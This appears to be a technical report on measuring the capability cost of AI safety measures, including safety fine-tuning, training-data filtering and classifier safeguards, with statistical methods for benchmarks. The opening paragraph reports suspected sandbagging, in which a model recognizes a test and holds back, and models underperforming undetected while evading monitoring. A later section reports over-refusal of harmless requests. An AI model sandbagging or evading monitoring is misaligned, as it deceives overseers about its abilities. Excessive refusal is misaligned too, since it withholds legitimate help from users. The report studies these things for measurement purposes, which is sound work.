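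A model may also score below its ability on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognized it was being tested and held back, whether deliberately or not. This is only a guess, but OpenAI did find more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognizes tests. OpenAI had also found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. If thezvi is right, part of the drop on those tests would look like the effect of a safety measure even though the model's knowledge of biology hadn't changed.

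## Controlled experiments on open models: safety training and data filtering

Outsiders can't build a matched pair for GPT-6.1 Astra or Opus 4.7 because they don't have the weights. With an open model, anyone can download the weights, apply a safety measure, and test the model with and without it. Researchers have done this for two measures: training a finished model further to refuse harmful requests, and removing dangerous material from the data before training starts.

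### What ten minutes of safety training cost

Huang and colleagues, whose paper gave "safety tax" its technical sense, began with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Its developers had made it by training Qwen-32B-instruct, an ordinary chat model, on worked solutions with long chains of reasoning. This training raised the model's scores but made it less safe. On a set of 1,000 harmful questions, the share of harmful answers rose from 16.7% for the chat model to 60.4% for s1.1-32B.

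Huang and colleagues then trained s1.1-32B for five passes on one of two sets of 1,000 safety examples. Each example in DirectRefusal pairs a harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal. SafeChain has long, varied reasoning written by a DeepSeek model. The three reasoning tests are GPQA, the mathematics contest AIME24 and MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

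| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Mean | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered benchmark scores by an average of 30.9 points. The model then scored lower on all three tests than the chat model it came from, so the safety training took away more than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain roughly halved the harmful answers and lowered scores by 7.1 points. Training took about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain, on eight H200 chips.

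The SafeChain losses are less certain than the DirectRefusal ones. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the 10-point loss is three problems, and the loss on GPQA is 14 questions out of 198. An earlier paper also found that SafeChain could improve reasoning on some tests. But all three scores fell in this experiment, so some loss is likely.

DirectRefusal probably lowers benchmark scores more than SafeChain does because it also trains the model to cut its reasoning short. Over five passes through the data, the model is trained 5,000 times to stop thinking after a few words. This hurts its performance on mathematics problems, which it solves by reasoning at length, and its MATH500 score fell by 42.8 points. SafeChain preserves long reasoning but gives the model a less uniform pattern to copy, which may be why more harmful answers get through.

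If this is right, much of the tax comes from the format of the examples and little from learning to refuse. Training a third version of the model on harmless questions with equally short reasoning would help separate the two effects, but Huang and colleagues' main experiments don't include one.

Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model. Training on DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. Training on SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's score by 1.0 point and LIMO32B's by 8.1. It also didn't make LIMO32B safer, as the model's harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. So a given gain in safety doesn't come with a fixed loss in reasoning, and safety training can lower reasoning scores without making a model safer. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek32B lost so little because the SafeChain text, which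 came from a related model, resembled its own.

### Safety examples in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that idea. They asked the model to restate the reasoning and answer in each safety training example in its own words. If the model wrote more than 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it, they kept the original text. They then trained the model on either the original or the restated examples, using the same settings for both.

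The experiments used the model s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B. Besides DirectRefusal, they used two datasets: STAR-1, which contains reasoning based on written safety policies, and R1-ACT, which contains reasoning about the harm of each request in fixed steps. The reasoning score is the mean of GPQA Diamond, MATH500, the school mathematics test GSM8K and the broad knowledge test MMLU-Pro. The safety score is the share of safe responses, averaged over three tests. Before safety training, the model scored 57.8 on reasoning and 38.3 on safety.

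| Dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, restated text | Tax, original | Tax, restated | Safety, original | Safety, restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 39.3 | 9.1 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 17.1 | 13.7 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 36.7 | 15.5 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Restating the examples removed about three-quarters of the tax with DirectRefusal, more than half with R1-ACT and only a fifth with STAR-1. Between 9 and 16 points of the tax remained. With DirectRefusal, the restated examples also made the model a little less safe. The share of safe responses on WildJailbreak, a test of resistance to jailbreaks, fell from 98.8% to 91.2%.

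In a further experiment by Xie and colleagues, the model drifted less from its original behaviour and scored higher on reasoning as the share of restated examples rose. This supports their explanation that training on unfamiliar text harms reasoning. But restating a very short piece of reasoning may also lengthen it, which could help for the reason given earlier, even if the wording were no more familiar to the model.

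Ten examples were also enough to make the model refuse harmful requests. If that holds for other models, most of the 1,000 examples in a typical dataset increase the safety tax but do little to make the model safer.

Some of the lost points don't reflect worse reasoning. R1-ACT in its original form lowered the MMLU-Pro score from 28.7 to 4.3. Most questions on that test have ten options, so a model that guessed would get about 10%. A model can score well below that only if it often fails to give an answer the grader recognizes. The model may have run out of tokens, since Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 for the reasoning and the answer together. That limit could also explain why s1.1-7B, before any safety training, scored only half as much on this test as an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size.

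### Can the tax fall to zero?

Sun and colleagues claim that their method, SAVeR², effectively eliminates the tax. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, and each step follows a gradient, the direction that most improves some objective. Let s be the direction that most improves safety, r the direction that most improves reasoning, and η the size of the step. The reasoning performance lost to the safety part of one step is then approximately

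loss = −η × (s · r)

The dot product s · r is positive when the two directions broadly agree and negative when they conflict. If they conflict, SAVeR² removes the part of the safety step that works against reasoning:

corrected s = s − (s · r / |r|²) × r

In two dimensions, for example, let r be (1, 0) and s be (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1, and the corrected step is (0, 1), which still improves safety but no longer worsens reasoning.

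The guarantee is limited because the formula ignores terms that are tiny for a single step but add up over many, and Sun and colleagues prove only an upper limit on their sum. The guarantee also covers reasoning only as measured on the training problems. If those include few programming tasks of a certain kind, the correction can do little to protect that skill.

SAVeR² also uses reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o grading both the reasoning and the final answer for safety, and mixes in problems from mathematics, programming and other fields. The next table gives the results for three DeepSeek reasoning models. The reasoning score is the mean of five tests, and the safety score is the mean of eight measures.

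| Parameters | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Tax | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 | −1.5 | 31.0 | 82.7 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 0.7 | 44.0 | 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | −0.5 | 60.8 | 94.3 |

(The paper gives 65.8 for the 14-billion model's safety before training, but the eight scores average 60.8.)

All three average taxes are within 1.5 points of zero, but the 7-billion-parameter model may have lost some programming skill. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, a loss of about ten problems out of 166. A drop of that size could be due to chance. However, Sun and colleagues compare seven versions of this model, safety-trained with different methods, and all seven scored below the original. Either every method reduces this model's programming skill, or the original scored high by chance in the single run used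 for all seven comparisons. The pattern does not appear at 1.5 billion parameters.

The untrained model is the wrong baseline for SAVeR², which trains on reasoning problems as well as safety examples. C, the score without the safety measure, should come from a model trained on the reasoning problems alone. Sun and colleagues use that baseline in their mathematics for a single step, but their published scores use the untrained model. If the reasoning problems alone would have raised the 14-billion-parameter model's mean by 3 points, the tax would be 2.5 points, although the table shows a bonus of 0.5.

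One of the paper's tests suggests that this matters. Without the reasoning problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.1% on LiveCodeBench, almost 10 points below the model before safety training, and 90.6% on MATH500, about 2 points below. With the problems but without the gradient correction, it scored 32.5% and 90.6%. Adding the correction raised the scores by 1.2 points on LiveCodeBench, or two test problems, and 2.5 points on MATH500. So the method seems to reduce the harm from safety training partly by adding other training that makes up for it. A developer may not care about this distinction, but anyone measuring the safety tax has to separate the effect of the added training from that of the safety training.

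The reasoning tests also don't detect an increase in false refusals. On three tests made up of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the 7-billion-parameter model in the table refused 47.7% of requests, compared with 4.7% before safety training. Extra training on such requests reduced the rate to 22.3% but lowered the safety score on two tests from 99.0 to 96.1. Mathematics problems rarely resemble harmful requests, so mathematics scores can stay the same while the model refuses many more harmless requests of other kinds.

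The starting model seems to matter at least as much as the dataset. Xie and colleagues found that training on STAR-1 lowered the MATH500 score of s1.1-7B by 27.1 points, while Sun and colleagues found that it lowered the score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model by only 2.4. The two teams may have trained and tested differently, but results this far apart mean that STAR-1 has no single safety tax. Most of the 31-point loss that Huang and colleagues first found therefore looks avoidable. It is less certain that the last few points can be avoided, because no experiment here combines a clean baseline with a method as good as SAVeR².

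### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering is more expensive to test than safety fine-tuning, because researchers have to train at least two models from scratch. The filter is meant to lower scores in the dangerous domain, so the safety tax on ordinary users is whatever performance the model loses in other domains.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strong filter removed every document with two or more terms from a list associated with biological threats, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. In a weaker version, a small language model reviewed the documents flagged in the final phase and put back those it judged harmless, almost half of them, which left 5.0% removed. The filtered models were trained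 on some documents more than once so that all models trained on the same number of tokens. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The test of dangerous knowledge was WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The model trained without a filter got about 50% of them right, only slightly more than the 46% anyone would get by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. One leaves out the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model rates each answer without seeing the other options.

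On the version with separate ratings, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the other version, filtering lowered the score less than circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. The filtered models still resisted learning the missing biology after further training on 300 million tokens of it, whereas training on ordinary encyclopaedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking.

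The error bars in these results come from repeated attacks on the models, not from repeated training runs. Two runs with the same data can differ a little by chance, so a real loss of about a point in general performance could have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, one with and one without material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They measured how much of a skill survived after subtracting what guessing would achieve:

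skill kept = (filtered score − chance) / (unfiltered score − chance)

On questions about such weapons, the filtered model's accuracy was 2.9 percentage points lower, at 30.8% instead of 33.7%. Chance is 25%, so accuracy above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which Anthropic reports as a 33% reduction. The company gives an uncertainty of 0.4 points for each score. If these are standard errors, the true fall is probably between 1.8 and 4.0 points, or between 21% and 46% of the accuracy above chance.

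No general test showed a significant drop at the chosen filtering threshold, though the mathematics results were noisy. The threshold sets how harmful a document must look before the filter removes it, and a stricter one loses more ordinary chemistry and biology. It was also hard to choose a good filter without training a model on the filtered data. The classifier that best recognized harmful sample texts needed too much computation to run on the whole dataset, so Chen and colleagues used it to double-check a less demanding one. The model trained on the resulting data showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data.

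Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid individual words and phrases from training and kept the rest of each document. Their budget did not allow for models large enough to be dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

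The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering individual tokens slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on other subjects. For the same loss of medical skill, it hurt biology performance less than removing whole documents did.

Rathi and Radford also compared the models by computing power. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These figures don't translate into benchmark points, because a large difference in computing power may mean only a few points on a test where both models score close to chance.

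Filtering can also affect refusals. After training to refuse only medical questions, the model with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model with medical tokens removed distinguished between the two better than an unfiltered model did. A filter can therefore make a model harder to train afterwards even when its benchmark scores don't change.

### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

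These experiments removed biology, medicine or weapons knowledge, while the largest disputes about withheld models in 2026 concern hacking. The results may not carry over to hacking, because a filter needs a reasonably clear boundary between what to remove and what to keep. Instructions for making a virus more contagious are a small part of what people write, and a model trained without them can still write good programs. Hacking knowledge is much harder to separate from programming knowledge. For example, an explanation of how a program can write past the end of its allotted memory can help readers either exploit the flaw or avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses coding as its example of the trade-off between safety and usefulness, because the same skill has legitimate uses and could help in an attack.

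*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) attaches a special marker to hazardous text instead of deleting it. In biology, general encyclopaedia text was enough to preserve the model's other knowledge. In cybersecurity, harmless knowledge is closer to the hazardous kind and the model tends to refuse too much, so the researchers added 4,173 security documents for it to retain, almost five for each of the 849 documents they marked as hazardous. Their keywords for offensive tools include nmap and Burp Suite, which security staff use to check their own networks and websites. A filter that removed every page about these programs would also make a model worse at defence.

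Programming, the skill most closely related to hacking, is also more valuable than biology, because it is a large part of what developers sell these models for. A slight loss in biology, like the one Rathi and Radford found, matters mainly to people who work in the life sciences.

Missing knowledge may not much limit a model that helps hackers either. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models did well. A model looking for software flaws usually has the source code, and it can run the program, read the error messages and try again, so it might work out a type of attack it has never read about. WMDP-Bio mostly tests recall, while tests like ExploitBench require many steps of practical work, so a filter that reduces recall scores to chance might barely affect scores on practical tests.

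Anthropic's explanation that Mythos Preview's cyber skill came from its broader skill with code supports the same conclusion. If that is right, removing only the texts about hacking would leave most of the skill in place, and removing enough to limit it would damage ordinary programming. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider it an open question whether filtering can limit skills so closely tied to useful ones. They are cautious even though Casper and O'Brien also led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments and have good reason to be optimistic about filtering.

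### From small models to frontier models

Small models have little dangerous ability for a filter to remove. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so no filter could have lowered its true ability by more than that. Even using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, Rathi and Radford found that their models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for exam questions to reveal a filter's effect. Mythos 5, which succeeded in most of its attempts at Anthropic's Firefox test, has far more of this ability. A filter could in principle remove almost all of it, or very little if the model can work out what is missing.

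It isn't clear which of these becomes more likely as models grow. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models got larger, but the largest was tiny by commercial standards. Casper and colleagues note that larger models may need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each example. They also cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open models. They don't regard that result as decisive, because the details of a filter matter and developers rarely disclose them.

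The loss of general ability from filtering could also change with model size. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that a filter's effect depends on the number of parameters, and that using no filter can be best. The paper is about removing low-quality text, so it is only indirect evidence about safety filters. But if large models can learn something useful from documents that make small models worse, a safety filter that doesn't lower general scores at 7 billion parameters might lower them in a much larger model.

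Developers could answer these questions by training a filtered and an unfiltered version of a large model and publishing both sets of scores. OpenAI has said it filtered the training data for gpt-oss, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies have the money for such experiments but are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. She attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

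Experiments with safety fine-tuning have a similar problem. Huang and colleagues added a separate training stage that used only safety examples, which they describe as a simplified version of real practice. DeepSeek trained its R1 model for helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together in the last stage, which is closer to SAVeR². The safety tax on commercial models may therefore be much smaller than the early experiments suggest.

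Sun and colleagues also applied SAVeR² to the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, using 1,024 chips. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3, a tax of 1.3 points. Its score on a test of whether the reasoning itself is safe, not only the final answer, rose much more, from 38.0% to 73.0%. Of these experiments, this one used the model closest to the frontier, but MMLU is the only general benchmark reported, and it tests knowledge more than long reasoning or programming, where the smaller models had lost most.

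Some open models are capable enough for researchers to study the safety tax on cyber skills. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months before them. Researchers could give such a model safety training and measure how far its scores fall on cyber tests it did well on before. Testing a data filter would be far more expensive, since they would have to retrain the whole model from scratch without the dangerous material.

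## How to design a measurement that isolates the safety measure

An experiment measures the tax only from the safety measures that differ between the two versions it compares.

### Four comparisons

| Comparison | Example | What the gap contains | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A withheld model and a later public one | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | every difference between the models | published scores |
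| The same weights with and without safeguards | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | the tax from the added safeguards | access to the unguarded version |
| One model before and after safety training | s1.1-32B and its DirectRefusal version | the tax from that training | the weights from just before it |
| Two training runs, one on filtered data | the *Deep Ignorance* models | the tax from the filter, plus chance differences between runs | the data and the money for two full runs |

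Comparing a withheld model with a later public one is the easiest method and the least informative. A difference-in-differences estimate can help isolate the safety measure's effect, but it requires assuming how the public model would have scored without the measure.

Running the same weights with and without safeguards removes that problem. A developer could make the test more precise by saving the state of the work when a safeguard stops a task, then continuing from there in two copies, one with the main model and one with the fallback model. The difference between the results is the tax on that attempt. A third run, in which the fallback model starts the task from the beginning, would show whether the handover itself hurts the result, which Anthropic's averages for Terminal-Bench do not settle.

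A test before and after safety training needs a control, a copy of the model that gets the same amount of training on harmless examples of the same length and format.

Chance differences between training runs also make the effect of data filtering harder to measure. Suppose repeated training runs on identical data produce scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The gap between one filtered and one unfiltered run then has a standard error of 0.7 points, however many questions the tester asks. Averaging three runs of each kind would reduce it to 0.4 points.

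The combined tax of two safety measures isn't always the sum of their separate taxes. Suppose a model scores 80% on a cyber test, and filtering its training data lowers the score to 50%. A classifier that routes every request to a weaker model lowers it to 40%, with or without the filtering. Measured separately, the taxes are 30 and 40 points, but together the two measures lower the score by only 40 points.

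The same overlap makes it hard to tell which measure produced a refusal. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted refusals by guardrails, which are filters placed in front of a model, separately from refusals by the model itself. The system refused 100 of 100 requests with one guardrail and 91 with another. The first guardrail produced 99 of the 100 refusals. The second produced none of the 91, which all came from the model, so removing that guardrail would not have changed the total.

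### Sampling error

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of the tasks its creators could have chosen, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. For a score p on n independent tasks, each marked right or wrong, the standard error is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

On CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, a score of 73% has a standard error of √(0.73 × 0.27 / 1,507), or 1.1 points. The gap between two scores is less certain than either score, because both contain error:

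standard error of the gap = √(first error² + second error²)

The true gap lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured gap about 95% of the time. The next table applies this to three gaps from earlier sections, assuming one attempt at each task.

| Benchmark and models | Gap | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 0.7 | 1.6 | −2.5 to 3.9 |
| CyberGym, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 7.1 to 12.9 |
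| SWE-bench Verified, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | −2.1 to 3.1 |

So chance can easily explain the difference between 73.1 and 73.8, but not the one between 73.1 and 83.1. The half-point gap on SWE-bench Verified is also well within the error. (Anthropic averaged five attempts at each SWE-bench problem, which makes the true error somewhat smaller.)

The standard errors for CyberGym are probably too small, because the tasks aren't independent. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from 188 software projects, an average of about eight per project. A model that can't produce a valid input file for one video program will probably fail several tasks from that program. When Miller recalculated the standard errors on three other benchmarks with grouped questions, they grew by a factor of between 1.1 and 3. Even if the factor on CyberGym were 3, the gap between Mythos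 Preview and Opus 4.7 would still be 2.2 standard errors.

Smaller tests give much less precise scores. Anthropic puts the standard error on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 at 3.5 to 5 points per model. If OpenAI's runs were about as noisy, GPT-6.2 Astra's 9-point gain over GPT-6 Astra is 1.3 to 1.8 standard errors of the difference, and chance could explain it.

The more rows a table has, the more likely it is to show a "significant" gap by chance. If no safety measure had any effect, each row would still have a 5% chance of showing such a gap, and ten independent rows would have a 40% chance of showing at least one. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of rows, which gives 0.5% for ten rows. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six open models on 1,497 questions and concluded that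 claims about their ranking hold up only if the analysis corrects for the number of comparisons and compares the models question by question.

### Comparing the same tasks

The formulas above treat two models as if they had taken different exams. When both attempt the same tasks, a paired comparison is more precise, because tasks that both pass or both fail no longer add any noise. If only the unguarded model solves b tasks and only the guarded one solves c, then

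gap = (b − c) / n

standard error of the gap ≈ √(b + c) / n

The approximation holds when the gap is small. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a gap of 1.2 points is six tasks. If the unguarded model solves six tasks that the guarded one fails, and the guarded model solves none that the unguarded one fails, the standard error of the gap is 0.5 points. If those counts are 26 and 20, the gap is the same but the standard error is 1.4 points.

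The exact McNemar test makes this comparison by treating each task on which the models differ as a fair coin toss. Six tosses all land on the same side about 3% of the time, so the first result is probably real. A split at least as uneven as 26 to 20 happens about 46% of the time. Readers can't distinguish these cases from a table that gives only the two scores.

Comparing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 task by task isn't enough to establish the half-point gap between them, so the tester also needs repeated trials. Half a point on 500 tasks is only two or three tasks. If chance alone decided which model passed each of three tasks, the same model would pass all three 25% of the time.

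### Repeated trials

A model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified with two harnesses, running each configuration ten times. The lowest and highest scores for the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Small differences early in a run can decide the result. In one case, two runs of the same model were identical for 93 tokens. The model then searched for the faulty code in a single file in one run and in the whole directory in the other. In the first run, it put the fix in the wrong place and failed, while in the second it succeeded.

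This happened even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token and should in theory give the same answer every time. *SafeStart* (2026), which tests whether a cheaper way of running models makes them less safe, reports the same problem. In reruns of unchanged models on 472 harmful requests in a different order, the share of harmful answers moved by as much as 2.75 points. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the model under test and can make the score depend more on the choice of questions.

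Averaging several runs works better, but detecting small effects takes many runs. At the typical noise level that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs per model, and a 1-point difference takes about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs, so a half-point difference would take about 140, or about 31 at the lowest noise level they observed.

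Pairing and averaging work best together. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. In an unpaired test with one attempt per problem, two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be detectable. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

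When the safeguard is a classifier, the tester can avoid most of the work by repeating only the tasks the classifier stops. On all other tasks, the guarded and unguarded versions are the same system, so any difference between their scores is noise. If the classifier always stops the same 15 of 500 problems, and the unguarded model solves 80% of those while the guarded system solves 63%, the tax is 0.5 points on the full benchmark. Running both versions once on the 15 problems gives a standard error of 0.5 points, which is as large as the tax itself. Running them five times reduces the error to 0.2 points, which is small enough to detect the tax.

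### When a test finds no difference

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. A common standard is that a test should detect a real effect 80% of the time, which requires an effect of at least about 2.8 standard errors. For an unpaired comparison on CyberGym, that is 4.5 points. If a safety measure lowered the score by 3 points, such a test would miss the loss slightly more than half the time.

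The smallest difference a test can detect is larger on short benchmarks. In one of Miller's worked examples, a paired test with 198 questions, the length of GPQA Diamond, can detect a difference of at least 13.2 points with one answer per question, or at least 7.5 points with ten. He estimates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,000 questions under reasonable assumptions.

To show that a tax is negligible, a developer has to set a limit in advance for what counts as negligible, then show that the whole range of plausible values lies below it. If the limit is 1 point, the SWE-bench Verified result in the table above doesn't meet it, because the range extends to 3.1. The result supports only the weaker claim that the safeguards probably lower the score on that benchmark by no more than about 3 points.

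Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends two checks on the test itself. The tester first compares a model with itself, which should give a difference of zero, and then measures a change of known strength to see whether the test detects it. For a safety tax, the known change could be a classifier set to block a random 2% of tasks. If the test misses this change, it would probably also miss a real tax of the same size.

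### How the weights decide the total

A single figure for a whole product depends on how much each row counts:

total tax = sum of (weight × tax on each row)

The weights add up to 1. In the following example, all the numbers are invented.

| Row | Tax | Equal weights | Weights by general use | Weights for a security firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 1 | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| Office work | 0 | 25% | 45% | 20% |
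| Graduate science | 8 | 25% | 4% | 0% |
| Cybersecurity | 40 | 25% | 1% | 40% |
| Total tax | | 12.3 | 1.2 | 16.4 |

The same product has a safety tax of 12 points, 1 point or 16 points, depending on how the rows are weighted. Each total measures something different, so a developer who publishes one should also publish the weights and the separate rows.

Weighting subjects by usage seems the most natural choice for a product, though safeguards can distort the weights. If biologists stop using the model because it keeps refusing their requests, biology gets less weight and the measured tax falls. Calculating the weights from usage records that predate the safeguard avoids this problem.

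Choosing which benchmarks to include is a form of weighting, because every benchmark left out has a weight of zero. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May 2026, estimates that Mythos Preview was about one month ahead of the general trend on the benchmarks that Epoch AI includes in its index. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro and adding a few other tests raised the estimate to two months. Anthropic's own version of the index implies five to seven months, partly because it uses different benchmarks and partly because its trend line includes only Anthropic's models.

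An overall score can also hide a change completely. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested models on seven kinds of behaviour after training some of them on harmful advice. Two kinds shifted clearly, but the overall score didn't change.

### Equal effort and equal cost

Two models at the same effort level don't necessarily do the same amount of reasoning, and reasoning doesn't help every model equally. When Wang, Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5 on CyberGym, switching on its thinking mode raised its score from 7.7% to 22.0%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.9% without thinking and improved only slightly with it, so GPT-5 trails by about 10 points only when thinking is off.

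The effect of safety training can depend on how much the model reasons before answering. Kaplan trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was partly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked normal until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Testing at several effort levels is therefore safer, because a tester who uses only one could misjudge what training has done to a model.

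Models given equal token budgets can also differ in cost. *How good is Mythos?* finds that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network when both had the same number of tokens. But GPT-5.5 cost a fifth to a quarter as much per token, so it would probably have done better at equal cost. The gaps in Anthropic's launch chart also aren't adjusted for Opus 4.7's lower price.

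A buyer can spend the savings on further attempts, but these help less than one might expect. One model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of problems on the first attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts. The second figure would have been 88% if the attempts were independent, but the model tended to fail the same problems again. The buyer also needs a way to recognize the successful attempt.

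The fairest comparison plots a curve for each model, with cost per task on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis. The vertical distance between the curves is the tax in points at equal cost, and the horizontal distance is the extra cost of reaching the same score. Prices measure cost imperfectly because they include a profit margin that the developer can change at any time. The cost of a single run also depends on how one counts text that the model has already processed, which Anthropic charged at a tenth of the normal input rate for one programming test.

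A poor set-up can understate a model's ability at any budget. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 79.6% on OSWorld-Verified. In June it reported 85.4%, after repairing a zoom tool and allowing longer responses. If these changes wouldn't have helped Opus 4.7, the gap between the two models was 7.4 points instead of 1.6.

To avoid mistaking such faults for a tax, the tester should put equal effort into improving the set-up for both versions, using practice tasks that don't count towards the score. If only the withheld model gets a carefully tuned harness, the measured gap will be too large.

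### What a developer would have to publish

Most of the uncertainty about the commercial models comes from missing details that the developers already have. To let outsiders measure a safety tax, a developer would have to publish the following for each row:

- Whether each safeguard was on or off, and whether it blocked requests or handed them to another model. Zapier, an automation company, ran Opus 5.5 on its AutomationBench without a fallback, which lowered the score, according to Anthropic.
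- The fallback rate, the model that took over, and separate success rates for tasks with and without a fallback.
- The harness, with its time limits and token budget. At the second-highest effort level, one harness for Terminal-Bench ran out of time 2.7 times as often as the one Anthropic switched to.
- The effort level and the cost per task.
- The date and the exact version of the model and its safeguards, both of which can change after launch.
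- The result of every attempt at every task.
- The score of the same model without the safety measure, which is the ablation.

The exact version matters because developers often compress a model before release to make it cheaper to run. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, found that compressed open models still passed the usual safety tests but included unprompted stereotypes in about a quarter of their answers to open-ended questions. He argues that an evaluation is valid only for the version tested, and that evaluators should name the configuration people use.

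Publishing results for each task would make paired tests possible and let others remove faulty tasks. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious flaws in about 82 of its 500 problems. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the flawed ones, which *How good is Mythos?* treats as a sign of memorization. With the results for each problem, anyone could recalculate the gap without the flawed ones. Owners of private tests could publish a numbered list of passes and failures without revealing their questions.

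The ablation is the hardest item to supply, and the work it takes depends on the safety measure. The developer only has to switch off a classifier and run the test again. If the measure is safety training at the end of the process, the developer can test a copy of the model saved just before that stage, ideally alongside a control copy given the same amount of other training. If Anthropic tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skills in a separate late stage, it could measure the effect this way without retraining the whole model.

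Few developers would pay for a second full training run at the largest scale to measure the tax from a data filter. But developers could train filtered and unfiltered pairs of models at several smaller sizes and publish how the tax changes with model size. This would leave some doubt about the largest model, but much less than a single pair of small models would.
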